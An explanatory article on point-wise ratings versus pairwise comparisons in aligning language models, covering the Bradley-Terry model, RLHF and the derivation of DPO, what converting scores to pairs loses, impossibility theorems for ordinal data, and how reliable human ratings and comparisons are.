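# Point-wise and pairwise human feedback for aligning language models

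## Ratings, comparisons and how a language model learns from them

Point-wise and pairwise feedback are the two main ways to use human judgements of a language model's answers in its training. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text and writes by drawing from those probabilities one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It is first trained on a vast collection of documents, which makes it good at predicting text but not necessarily helpful or harmless. Developers therefore add a later stage, called alignment, in which people judge answers and an algorithm makes the kind of answer they liked more probable.

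With point-wise feedback, a person labels one response on its own. With pairwise feedback, the person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The choice affects what the data contain and which training methods can use them. The best-known methods use pairs, so developers with ratings often convert them into pairs.

### One prompt, four kinds of label

Suppose a user asks, "Can I freeze cooked rice?", and a model produces three answers on three occasions:

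- A: "Yes. Cool it quickly, freeze it in a sealed bag, and reheat it until it steams all the way through."
- B: "Yes, it freezes well in a sealed bag."
- C: "No. Freezing makes cooked rice poisonous."

A person could label them in any of these ways.

| Kind of label | Labels for the three answers |
|---|---|
| Thumb (point-wise, binary) | A up, B up, C down |
| Score from 0 to 4 (point-wise, continuous) | A 4, B 3, C 0 |
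| Plain comparison (pairwise) | A over B, A over C, B over C |
| Graded comparison (pairwise) | A slightly better than B, A much better than C, B much better than C |

A binary label has two values, good or bad. A continuous label is one that the training method treats as a number, so a five-step score counts as continuous even though annotators can't choose a value between steps. A graded comparison also records how much better the preferred response is. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) used a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They left out zero so that annotators had to favor one response. On their scale, A against B would get −1 and A against C would get −3.

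A plain comparison doesn't measure whether either answer is good, because a choice between two bad answers produces the same label as a choice between two excellent ones. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues gave their annotators a separate option, "Neither response is valid", for pairs with no acceptable answer. A comparison also needs two answers to the same prompt, while a thumbs-up, thumbs-down or score needs only one.

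An algorithm can use human judgements in a different form from the one in which people gave them. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) treats collecting and converting judgements as separate stages of a data pipeline. An evaluator first judges the responses, and the developer then turns the judgements into single rewards, pairs or ranked lists for training.

### Where the labels come from

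Paid annotators supply much of the public data. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) recruited about 1,000 people in the United States through the data company Scale AI and ended up with 21,362 scored responses, two for each of 10,681 prompts. Annotators scored each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people scored every response, and two more did so when the first three differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness. Annotators scored the two responses to a prompt one after the other, because the team's early analysis suggested that this gave better calibrated scores. Even a point-wise score may therefore be influenced by the other response. The same annotation tasks included the graded comparisons that became *HelpSteer2-Preference*.

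Comparisons can be inferred from forum votes, which cost nothing to collect. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset holds 385,000 comparisons of comments from 18 sections of the site Reddit. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), its compilers counted a comment as preferred to another if it was posted later but had a higher score. The timing matters because an older comment has had longer to gather votes. Each comparison is based on two point-wise scores, and *VPO* (2024) gives each score as upvotes minus downvotes, plus one.

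Red-team transcripts are records of people trying to make a model misbehave. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, published 38,961 such attempts by 324 crowdworkers. At the end of each conversation, the worker rated how well the attack had succeeded, from 0 to 4. A high score means a bad answer, so anyone who trains on these scores has to reverse them. Each conversation also took its own course, so its score can't be paired with one from a second conversation with the same opening. The pairwise data came from within the conversations, where the worker saw two candidate replies at every turn and chose the more harmful one. Showing two replies doubled the chances of catching bad behaviour, and Ganguli and colleagues used the workers' choices to train a model of harmlessness.

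Ordinary users give both kinds of feedback. A thumbs button under a chatbot's answer yields binary labels, usually for a prompt the chatbot answered only once. Comparisons come from sites that show two answers side by side. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses data from one such site, Arena, where visitors ask two anonymous models to build a website and vote for the result they prefer. The dataset has 6,858 comparisons. It excludes ties and includes only votes from people who spent one to ten minutes with the two websites.

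### From imitation to reward

After the first round of training, developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning. They collect good answers, from human experts or from a stronger model, and train the model to make those answers more likely. If π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, supervised fine-tuning minimises the average of −log π(y | x) over the collected answers. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain in the tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that this amounts to imitating the expert. The method cannot use examples of what to avoid, such as answer C from the rice example.

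To learn from bad answers as well, most methods assume that the labels reflect a reward r(x, y), a number that represents the quality of response y to prompt x. A reward model is a network that estimates this number. Developers typically build it from the fine-tuned language model by adding a final layer with a single output. The network can learn to predict scores directly by minimising the squared error, but learning from comparisons requires a rule that connects rewards to choices.

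The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For two responses A and B to the same prompt,

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

The symbol ≻ means "is preferred to", and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the rewards of the three rice answers were 4, 3 and 0, people would prefer A to B about 73 per cent of the time and B to C about 95 per cent of the time. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by modelling an inconsistent judge, who perceives each response's reward plus some random noise and picks the response with the larger total. The formula follows exactly if the noise terms are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve.

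Training then makes the observed choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the winner of a comparison and $y_l$ is the loser. This loss depends only on the reward gap, the difference between the two rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer about rice would not change any predicted choice, so comparisons alone cannot determine the level of the reward, which may vary from prompt to prompt.

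With a reward in hand, the developer trains the language model, now called the policy, to produce responses that earn more of it. The standard recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy that is normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over responses that the policy produces. This divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons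 for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, and without a restraint the policy could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The ideal policy π* multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by an exponential of the reward, then divides by the partition function Z(x), the total of these products for the prompt x, so that the probabilities sum to one. This policy is the best one because the objective for a given prompt can be rewritten as $-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on π, and the first reaches its maximum, zero, exactly when π equals π*.

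For example, suppose the three rice answers are the only possible responses, and the reference model gives each one with the probability in the third column.

| Answer | Reward | Reference model | Ideal policy, β = 1 | Ideal policy, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.20 | 0.514 | 0.368 |
| B | 3 | 0.50 | 0.472 | 0.558 |
| C | 0 | 0.30 | 0.014 | 0.075 |

The false answer nearly disappears at β = 1. At β = 2 the policy stays closer to the reference model, and B remains the most likely answer even though A has the higher reward. Z(x) is about 21.3 at β = 1 and 4.0 at β = 2.

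Z(x) is easy to compute when there are only three possible answers, but a real model has far too many to add up. Llama 3, the example Zeng and colleagues use, has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, which allows more than 10⁵⁰⁰ different responses of a hundred tokens. Even estimating Z(x) takes a lot of computation. For years, developers therefore worked toward the objective by trial and error instead of using the exact solution. In this approach, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy.

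### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues' method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the exact solution without computing Z(x). It trains the policy on comparisons, without a separate reward model and without sampling new responses during training. The derivation takes three steps.

**Step 1.** Take the logarithm of the solution and rearrange it, so that it gives the reward in terms of the ideal policy:

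$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

**Step 2.** Write out the reward gap between the two responses of a comparison. Both answer the same prompt, so the same Z(x) appears twice, with opposite signs:

$$r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \beta \log Z(x).$$

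The two terms in Z(x) cancel.

**Step 3.** Put what remains into the Bradley-Terry model, replace the unknown ideal policy by the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and ask for the parameters that make the observed choices most probable. This gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

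The quantity $\beta \log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ is the implicit reward. It is positive for responses that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. In the rice example with β = 1, the ideal policy's implicit rewards are 0.94 for A and −0.06 for B. Each is lower than the true reward, 4 for A and 3 for B, by log Z(x), which is about 3.06. This term cancels when one implicit reward is subtracted from the other, leaving the true reward gap of 1.00, and a comparison depends only on this difference. The term does not cancel for a single rated response, which is the main mathematical obstacle to using it in the same way.

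At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss gives both responses in a pair an equal chance of being preferred. Each update then raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with the most weight on pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. In their tests on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning.

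### Why pairs became the default

Learning from comparisons predates DPO. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used comparisons to train simulated robots and Atari players rather than language models. They showed people two video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They fitted a reward model to the answers using the Bradley-Terry rule and trained the agent on that reward with a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Most judgements took three to five seconds. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips in less than an hour from about 900 judgements, although a reward for backflips is hard to write by hand. Earlier researchers had also learned from comparisons, but on much simpler tasks.

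Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons to scores mainly because they had noticed in their own work that people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing. They also ran an experiment in which they replaced the comparisons with the true total reward of each clip, supplied by an oracle, and trained the reward model to predict that number. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely that predicting them was hard. On the Atari games, where they had reduced the rewards to little more than a plus or minus sign, neither format was consistently better. Because an oracle never scores carelessly, these results show how easily a network learns from each format, but not how consistently people score.

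The practice still carried over to language models. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) lists four representative datasets of human judgements. All four consist of pairs, including WebGPT, which also has a human score for each answer. Meta trained Llama 2 with more than a million binary comparisons.

DPO then required pairs, since its loss needs a winner and a loser for every prompt. A developer who has thumbs, scores or red-team ratings must pair each response with another to the same prompt before using it. UltraFeedback Binarized, a well-known training set, consists of pairs of answers that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10, with the winner in each pair chosen by score.

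## What is lost when ratings are turned into pairs

A developer can turn ratings into comparisons by checking which of two scores is higher, but cannot recover the scores from the comparisons. How much this matters depends on whether training would have used the lost information.

### Four scores, five pairs

Suppose a model gives four answers to one prompt, and an annotator scores them 9, 8, 2 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 10. Call the answers D, E, F and G. They form six pairs:

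| Pair | Scores | Gap | Record after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| D and E | 9, 8 | 1 | D over E |
| D and F | 9, 2 | 7 | D over F |
| D and G | 9, 2 | 7 | D over G |
| E and F | 8, 2 | 6 | E over F |
| E and G | 8, 2 | 6 | E over G |
| F and G | 2, 2 | 0 | none |

The developer keeps five pairs and discards the tie, which DPO can't use. Each record holds only the prompt, the winner and the loser. The record for D over E, two good answers with similar scores, has the same form as the record for D over F, a good answer and a bad one. If two poor answers to another prompt scored 2 and 1, their record would also have this form. A prompt with only one answer gives no pair, whatever that answer's score.

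Turning ratings into pairs discards the gap between two scores and their absolute level. It also discards any response that has no other response to pair with, or that ties with all the others. Cai, Song and colleagues (2023), in *ULMA*, object to all three losses and propose training on single rated responses instead.

Ties are especially common with binary labels, because two answers make a usable pair only if one has a thumbs-up and the other a thumbs-down. If a model is good enough that each answer has a 90 per cent chance of a thumbs-up, two independent answers get different labels only 18 per cent of the time. Even at 50 per cent, half the pairs are ties. A tie is still informative, because two answers with the same score probably have a reward gap near zero. The red-team transcripts are an extreme case because none of them can be paired, so Cai and colleagues could run DPO on their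 other datasets but not on that one.

### The level does not move the target, but the gap does

The ideal policy from the previous section shows what training would need to know if data were unlimited. Suppose someone adds a number b(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x, with a different number for each prompt if they like. The Bradley-Terry probabilities stay the same, as they did when every rice answer gained 10 points. The shift also cancels in the ideal policy:

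$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y)+b(x))/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y')+b(x))/\beta}} = \frac{e^{b(x)/\beta}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{e^{b(x)/\beta}\, Z(x)} = \pi^*(y \mid x).$$

Rafailov and colleagues state both facts as lemmas and conclude that a developer needs to find the reward only up to such a shift. This is because a language model must answer whatever prompt it receives. Its probabilities sum to one on each prompt separately, so it cannot move probability from a prompt where every answer is bad to one where every answer is good. If the reference model is equally likely to give either answer in each pair, the trained model should prefer the better answer by the same amount whether the two are scored 9 and 8 or 2 and 1.

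The gap does affect the ideal policy. Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\; e^{(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))/\beta}.$$

If a prompt has two possible answers that are equally likely under the reference model, and β = 1, the ideal policy gives the better answer 55 per cent of the time when the reward gap is 0.2 and 98 per cent of the time when it is 4. At β = 0.1, the figures are 88 per cent and almost 100, so the size of the gap matters less. As β approaches zero, the probability of the better answer approaches 1, and the order of the answers is enough to determine the ideal policy for that prompt.

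A single converted pair gives DPO no way to aim for a 55 per cent probability that the higher-rated response is preferred, rather than 98 per cent. Its loss is −log σ(t), where t is the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards and σ(t) is that probability. The loss keeps falling as t grows, from 0.31 at t = 1 to 0.018 at t = 4 and 0.0009 at t = 7. Developers stop training long before t becomes very large, but the stopping point does not depend on how far apart the original ratings were.

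Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem with two small datasets in *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*. The first contains a single pair of answers, scored 9 and 8. The policy that best fits this pair always gives the answer scored 9 and never the one scored 8, so the model unlearns a good answer. The second has three answers, scored 9, 1 and 0, but records only that the 9 beat the 0 and that the 1 beat the 0. A policy can fit both records perfectly no matter how often it gives the answer scored 1. A third record, of the 9 beating the 1, would have ruled this out. Keeping the score gaps would have too, since the 9 beat the 0 by nine points and the 1 beat it by only one.

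### Why the level still matters with limited data

Adding a prompt-only term b(x) to the reward does not change the ideal policy, but a network trained on a few thousand pairs may end up far from that policy. When a poor answer rated 2 is paired with a worse one rated 1, the pair shows which is better but contains no example of a good answer. Because networks generalise across prompts, making the answer rated 2 more likely on one prompt may also make similar answers more likely on others.

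An experiment by He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *AIR* suggests that this effect is large. They collected answers from 17 open models, had Llama 3.1 70B score them from 0 to 9, and built three sets of pairs with the same distribution of score gaps. The winning answer scored at least 8 in the high set, exactly 7 in the middle set and at most 6 in the low set. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each set with ordinary DPO. Across six benchmarks, the high set beat the low set by an average of 9.35 points on a 100-point scale. DPO does not use the scores, so the whole difference came from the choice of training pairs.

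The gap between scores was also useful for choosing pairs. Pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 gave better results than pairs with a gap of 1 (by 1.29 points) or 4 or more (by 5.42 points). He et al. suggest that small gaps are often noise and that pairs with large gaps are too easy to teach the model much. Their scores came from an AI judge, not from people. The high and low sets may also differ in other ways, for example if prompts with high-scoring answers are easier. Still, the result is a good reason to keep the scores after making the pairs, since filtering by level or gap requires them.

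Another option is to put the scores into the prompt. Zhang and colleagues turn each pair into two training examples. For a pair scored 9 and 8, one prompt specifies a score of 9 and the 9 is the preferred response, while the other specifies a score of 8 and the 8 is preferred. The model learns what responses at both levels look like and doesn't have to unlearn a good one. In use, the prompt specifies a score of 10. This improved on plain DPO for several models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and further tests suggested that the gain did not come only from doubling the number of examples.

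### Recovering gaps from choices

Comparisons can reveal gaps if people make the same choice many times and sometimes disagree. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that wins a fraction p of its comparisons with another has a reward that is higher by

$$r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2) = \log \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A response that wins 90 per cent of the time is therefore ahead by log 9, or about 2.2, while one that wins 60 per cent is ahead by about 0.4.

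*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) builds an algorithm on this idea. The algorithm compares a new behaviour with one fixed reference behaviour many times, averages the results to get a win rate, and converts that into an estimated reward. To save human effort, it requests comparisons only when the reward functions that still fit the earlier answers disagree about the new behaviour. Any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm that tolerates small errors can then train on the estimated rewards. The method requires a known rule connecting reward gaps to win rates, and judges who sometimes pick the worse option. Wang, Liu and Jin prove that if either condition fails, the best policy can be impossible to identify.

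If a judge always picks the better response, the comparisons reveal only the order of the responses, because the better one wins every time whether the gap is small or large. But if the judge errs more often when the gap is small, the error rate indicates its size. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that such noisy comparisons determine the reward more precisely than noiseless ones. The proof assumes infinite data, in which every pair appears many times, and it depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

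The assumed distribution of the noise can change which model looks better. Suppose one model improves a single answer enough that 99 per cent of people prefer the new version, while another improves four answers enough that 75 per cent prefer each new version. If the noise is logistic, the single improvement scores log 99, or 4.60, and the four together score 4 × log 3, or 4.39, so the first model looks better. If the noise is normal, the single improvement scores 2.33 and the four together score 2.70, so the second looks better. A developer has no obvious way of telling which assumption is right.

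Win rates may also fail to measure how much a difference between two answers matters, because they depend on how easily people notice it. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, describe two pairs of answers. In one pair the worse answer has an obvious spelling error, and in the other it contains dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the better answer in both pairs, so the Bradley-Terry model would assign them about the same gap in score, although the medical error is far more serious.

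A more basic problem is that preference datasets usually contain only one comparison of any two responses. A single win is consistent with a true win rate of 55 per cent or 99 per cent. A reward model gets around this partly by pooling similar cases. If, across many different pairs, answers that cite a source beat answers that don't 90 per cent of the time, the network can learn that citing a source adds about 2.2 to the reward. Sun and Shen (2024) prove in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that when each response takes part in few comparisons, a neural reward model's estimates still approach the true values as the data grow, under suitable conditions.

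Recovering the size of the gap between two answers from pairwise comparisons depends on noise in those comparisons, and converting ratings into pairs removes much of it. Once an annotator has scored D at 9 and E at 8, the resulting pair always ranks D above E, however small the difference. Some noise remains if similar answers are ranked in a different order on other prompts. A network may be able to estimate rough gaps from those reversals, but the annotator's ratings already gave the gaps directly.

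Choices between gambles measure gaps more directly. In the rice example, answers A, B and C had rewards of 4, 3 and 0. Someone who cares about average reward would be indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of A and a 25 per cent chance of C. This indifference shows that B's reward is three quarters of the way from C's to A's. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* proves that such choices recover the gaps up to a common scale, even from a judge who never makes mistakes.

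### Why order alone cannot always identify the best model

Sun and Shen argue that a reward model often doesn't need the gaps between ratings, because it only has to put responses in the right order. The order is enough to pick the best of several answers to one prompt. Training a language model is harder, because the same parameters have to serve every prompt, and a change that improves the answer to one may worsen the answer to another.

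Whitfill and Slocum turn this into a theorem about ordinal data, meaning comparisons that record only which response is better. They consider a developer who ranks whole models. If the ranking follows the usual axioms of decision theory, such as transitivity, an average of rewards over prompts and responses can represent it. The feasible models are those that the network can represent and that stay close enough to the reference model. They prove that no algorithm using only ordinal data returns the developer's favourite feasible model for every set of feasible models and every possible ranking.

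The proof needs only two models and two prompts. The example here is invented, but the steps follow Whitfill and Slocum's argument.

1. Suppose only two models are feasible, and they differ on just two prompts: a question about a drug dose and a request to rewrite an email. The careful model gives the better answer about the dose. The polished model writes the better email.
2. A hospital and a marketing agency each want to choose a model. They agree on which answer to each prompt is better, but they value the improvements differently, as in the table below.
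3. The two organisations agree on every comparison, so their datasets are identical, however many comparisons they collect.
4. An algorithm that receives the same data and the same feasible models returns the same model. If it returns the careful model, the agency gets the wrong one. If it returns the polished model, the hospital does.

| | Value to the hospital | Value to the agency |
|---|---|---|
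| Better answer about the dose | 10 | 1 |
| Better email | 1 | 10 |
| Preferred model | careful | polished |

Neither more data nor a better algorithm would help, because the comparisons never contained the missing information. The theorem doesn't depend on people disagreeing, so the hospital and the agency could also represent two possible views of a single developer. In Whitfill and Slocum's own, more lopsided example, one model fixes a critical medical error, which is worth 100, while another makes two small improvements worth 0.2 each. Counting wins favours the small improvements by two to one, although the medical fix is worth 250 times as much as both together.

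### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem depends on a trade-off between prompts. If a third feasible model gave both the better answer about the dose and the better email, the hospital and the agency would both choose it, and comparisons would be enough to find it. A model with unlimited capacity and no penalty for diverging from the reference model could give the best answer to every prompt, so only the order of answers to each prompt would matter.

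Real training penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model, which Whitfill and Slocum point out has the same effect as limiting how far it can move. In the earlier example with β = 1, the ideal policy moves further where the gain is larger, with a divergence of about 0.60 on the prompt with a gap of 4, compared with 0.005 on the prompt with a gap of 0.2. Without the gaps, there is no way to tell during training where moving is worthwhile. In a DPO run that Whitfill and Slocum tracked, the loss rose on 27 per cent of 100 held-out examples while the average fell. This fits the idea of a trade-off, although ordinary failures to generalise could produce the same pattern.

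Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, show how bad the result can be. They treat a pretrained model as a collection of strategies for answering, and later training as learning which one to use for each question. The model cannot distinguish between all questions, so some must share a strategy. The table below gives illustrative numbers for an example with the same structure as theirs, in which the model must use one strategy for three questions.

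| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total quality | Rivals beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| Specialised | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Cautious | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

The cautious strategy has the highest total quality even though it isn't the best on any question. The last column gives the number of rivals each strategy beats, added up over the three questions. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback would choose the quick strategy because it in effect picks the one with the highest count. This election rule is called the Borda count.

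Zhao and colleagues' main theorem covers any algorithm and any pretrained model, provided there are far more possible questions than strategies. Even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, there is some measure of quality on which the best reachable model beats the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. Noise in the comparisons does not always help. If people choose responses in proportion to their quality, scores of 0.9 and 0.3 produce a 75 per cent win rate, and so do scores of 0.09 and 0.03. The win rate therefore doesn't show how much quality is at stake on each question, and Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst case can then be even worse than with error-free comparisons.

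These are worst cases, and DPO's good results on sentiment, summaries and dialogue are evidence that comparisons often work well enough. Zhao and colleagues think the problem is most serious for reasoning, where checking one's work is a cautious strategy that often looks like wasted effort. They paired two correct answers to each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions. Only one answer in each pair included backtracking, in which the model abandons a line of thought and tries again. Gemini 2.0 Pro, used in place of a human annotator, chose the answer without backtracking in a large majority of cases. A developer could tell annotators to reward backtracking, but would first have to find out that it is useful.

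Ratings avoid the impossibility only if a point means the same on every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two reward functions rank all models identically exactly when

$$r_1(x, y) = a\, r_2(x, y) + b(x), \qquad a > 0.$$

The shift b(x) can differ between prompts, but the multiplier a has to be the same for all of them. An annotator can therefore be strict about medicine and lenient about emails without making the scores less useful. But suppose an annotator gives the better answer a 9 and the worse one a 2 on every prompt, whether the difference is a dangerous dose or a clumsy sentence. The scores are then no more useful than the comparisons for choosing between the careful model and the polished one.

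The steps of the scale must also be equal in value. Whitfill and Slocum doubt that ordinary rating scales meet this condition, so they asked annotators how much money each improvement was worth to them. A scale from 0 to 4 is also too short to show that one improvement is worth 100 and another 0.2, because its largest gap is only four times its smallest. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is coarser still, and rounding a score to good or bad also loses statistical information.

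But a developer may not need many scores. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier result showing that adding a few numerical judgements to the rankings in an election keeps the outcome within a constant factor of the best. The number needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from 100 candidates to 10,000 multiplies it by four. For language models, annotators might flag especially poor responses or record how strong a particular preference is. These judgements would have to track real quality closely, and Zhao and colleagues leave open how to collect them in practice.

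## How reliable ratings and comparisons are

Scores can record how much better one answer is than another, which comparisons leave out, but every score also contains errors unrelated to the answer. Some annotators are generous and others strict, and the same person may give the same answer a 3 in the morning and a 4 in the afternoon. If these errors are large compared with the real differences between answers, the extra detail in a score is mostly noise.

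### Generous and strict raters

A simple model separates the two kinds of error. When rater i scores response y, the score is

$$s_i(y) = q(y) + b_i + \varepsilon.$$

Here q(y) is the quality of the response and $b_i$ is the rater's personal offset, which is positive for a generous rater and negative for a strict one. The last term, ε, is random noise that differs for every rating. Suppose the offset and the noise each have a standard deviation of 1, and all these errors are independent, so their variances add.

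If one rater scores both A and B, the rater's offset cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Only the two noise terms remain, so the variance of the difference is 1 + 1 = 2. If different raters score A and B, their two offsets also remain, and the variance is 4. When A is truly better by one point and the errors are normally distributed, a single rater ranks the answers wrongly 24 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for two raters.

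A comparison always comes from one person, so the rater's offset applies to both responses and cancels, as Z(x) does in the DPO loss. The offset also cancels when one person rates every response to a prompt and those ratings are compared with each other. It remains when a developer compares scores across raters, for example by keeping every answer that anyone scored 3 or higher. Subtracting each rater's average score removes most of the offset, but only if each rater has scored many answers and the mix of answers is similar across raters.

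Comparisons offer this protection but record only which answer is better. A person might compare two answers by silently scoring both and reporting which score is higher. The difference between the silent scores has a variance of 2, but the developer sees only its sign. When the answers are nearly equal in quality, the sign contains 2/π, or about 64 per cent, of the information about the quality gap that the numerical difference would contain. The table shows the variance at which a numerical difference would make the gap as hard to estimate from many judgements as the sign does.

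| What the developer collects | True gap near 0 | True gap of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Two scores from one rater | 2 | 2 |
| Two scores from different raters | 4 | 4 |
| One comparison, made by silent scoring | 3.1 | 6.7 |

When two answers are close in quality, comparing them is better than using scores from two different people but worse than using two scores from one person. When the answers are 2 points apart, comparison is the worst of the three, because nearly every comparison has the same result and so reveals little about the size of the gap. This assumes that comparing two answers is no easier than scoring them.

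### When comparing beats scoring

If people compared two responses by mentally scoring each one, a person's two scores would be at least as informative as their comparison, because a developer can always put the scores in order. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) points out that this argument holds only if both kinds of judgement have the same kind of noise.

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested whether people make more errors when they score items or when they compare them. They ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. For each task, they recruited 100 people and randomly assigned each one either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number. They then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both groups.

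| Task | Error when comparing | Error after converting scores | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
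| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Taglines and search results have no correct scores, so for those two tasks the error is how often people disagreed with one another. Each time is for a whole task, not for one answer.

Comparing was faster and more accurate than scoring in all seven tasks. Personal offsets can't explain the difference in accuracy, because Shah and colleagues converted each person's scores into comparisons separately, which cancelled the offsets. They conclude that people don't compare by scoring first. But the advantage varied widely. It was largest for distances between cities, where people had to produce a number in miles, and smallest for taglines, which people judged on originality, clarity and relevance. Judging a chatbot's answers is much more like judging taglines than estimating distances,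 so the large advantages in the table probably overstate what a developer would gain from comparisons.

Fewer errors per judgement still don't settle the matter, since each comparison holds less information. Shah and colleagues therefore worked out how accurately each method can recover the quality of d items from n judgements. They assume normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma_c$ for scores and $\sigma_o$ for comparisons. If the judgements are spread evenly and n is large, the best achievable average squared error per item is

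$$\text{scores: } \frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}, \qquad \text{comparisons: between } 0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \text{ and } \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}.$$

For two items as far apart in quality as the model allows, κ is the better item's chance of winning multiplied by its chance of losing. It is at most 1/4 and shrinks toward zero as the better item becomes almost certain to win.

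Both errors fall in proportion to d/n, so which method is better depends on the noise and the spread of quality, not on the amount of data. Comparisons are better if their noise is low enough, but the theorem's constants are too loose to locate the threshold. The theorem guarantees that comparisons are better only if the noise in scores, $\sigma_c$, is at least about 9 times the noise in comparisons, $\sigma_o$, and that scores are better only if $\sigma_o$ is at least about 70 times $\sigma_c$.

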